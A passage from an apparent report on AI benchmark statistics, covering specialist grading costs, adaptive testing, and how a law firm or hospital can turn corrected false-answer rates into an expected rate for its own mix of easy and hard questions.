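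Specialist grading is likely to be the main expense. At five minutes per response, specialists would need about 330 hours to grade enough responses to detect a gap of 4 points. Adding more questions would not replace this grading, because with only 400 specialist grades per domain, the adjusted gap would have a margin of error of more than 4 points even with unlimited questions.

In adaptive testing, a program chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions were enough for several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But adaptive tests require the difficulty of each question to be known in advance, so they can't be used to link the domains. Once the designer has linked them, adaptive testing can make it cheaper to test new models.

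### The raw rate in one's own field

A law firm might object that it doesn't care what the rate of false answers would be if law and health had the same mix of easy and hard questions, because its lawyers will see the false answers the model gives to their own questions.

The firm is right that the equal-mix rate isn't the one it needs. If it already uses the model, its lawyers can check a random sample of the model's answers and ignore the benchmark. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

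The benchmark's raw rate of 34% also differs from the rate the firm should expect, because it includes the judge's false alarms and depends on the designer's choice of questions. If only 20% of the firm's questions are hard, the corrected rates give an expected rate of false answers of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 42% = 18%. For a hospital where 70% of the questions are hard, the expected rate is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 38% = 29%. The hospital therefore has more need to check the model's answers, even though the raw rate is higher in the firm's domain.
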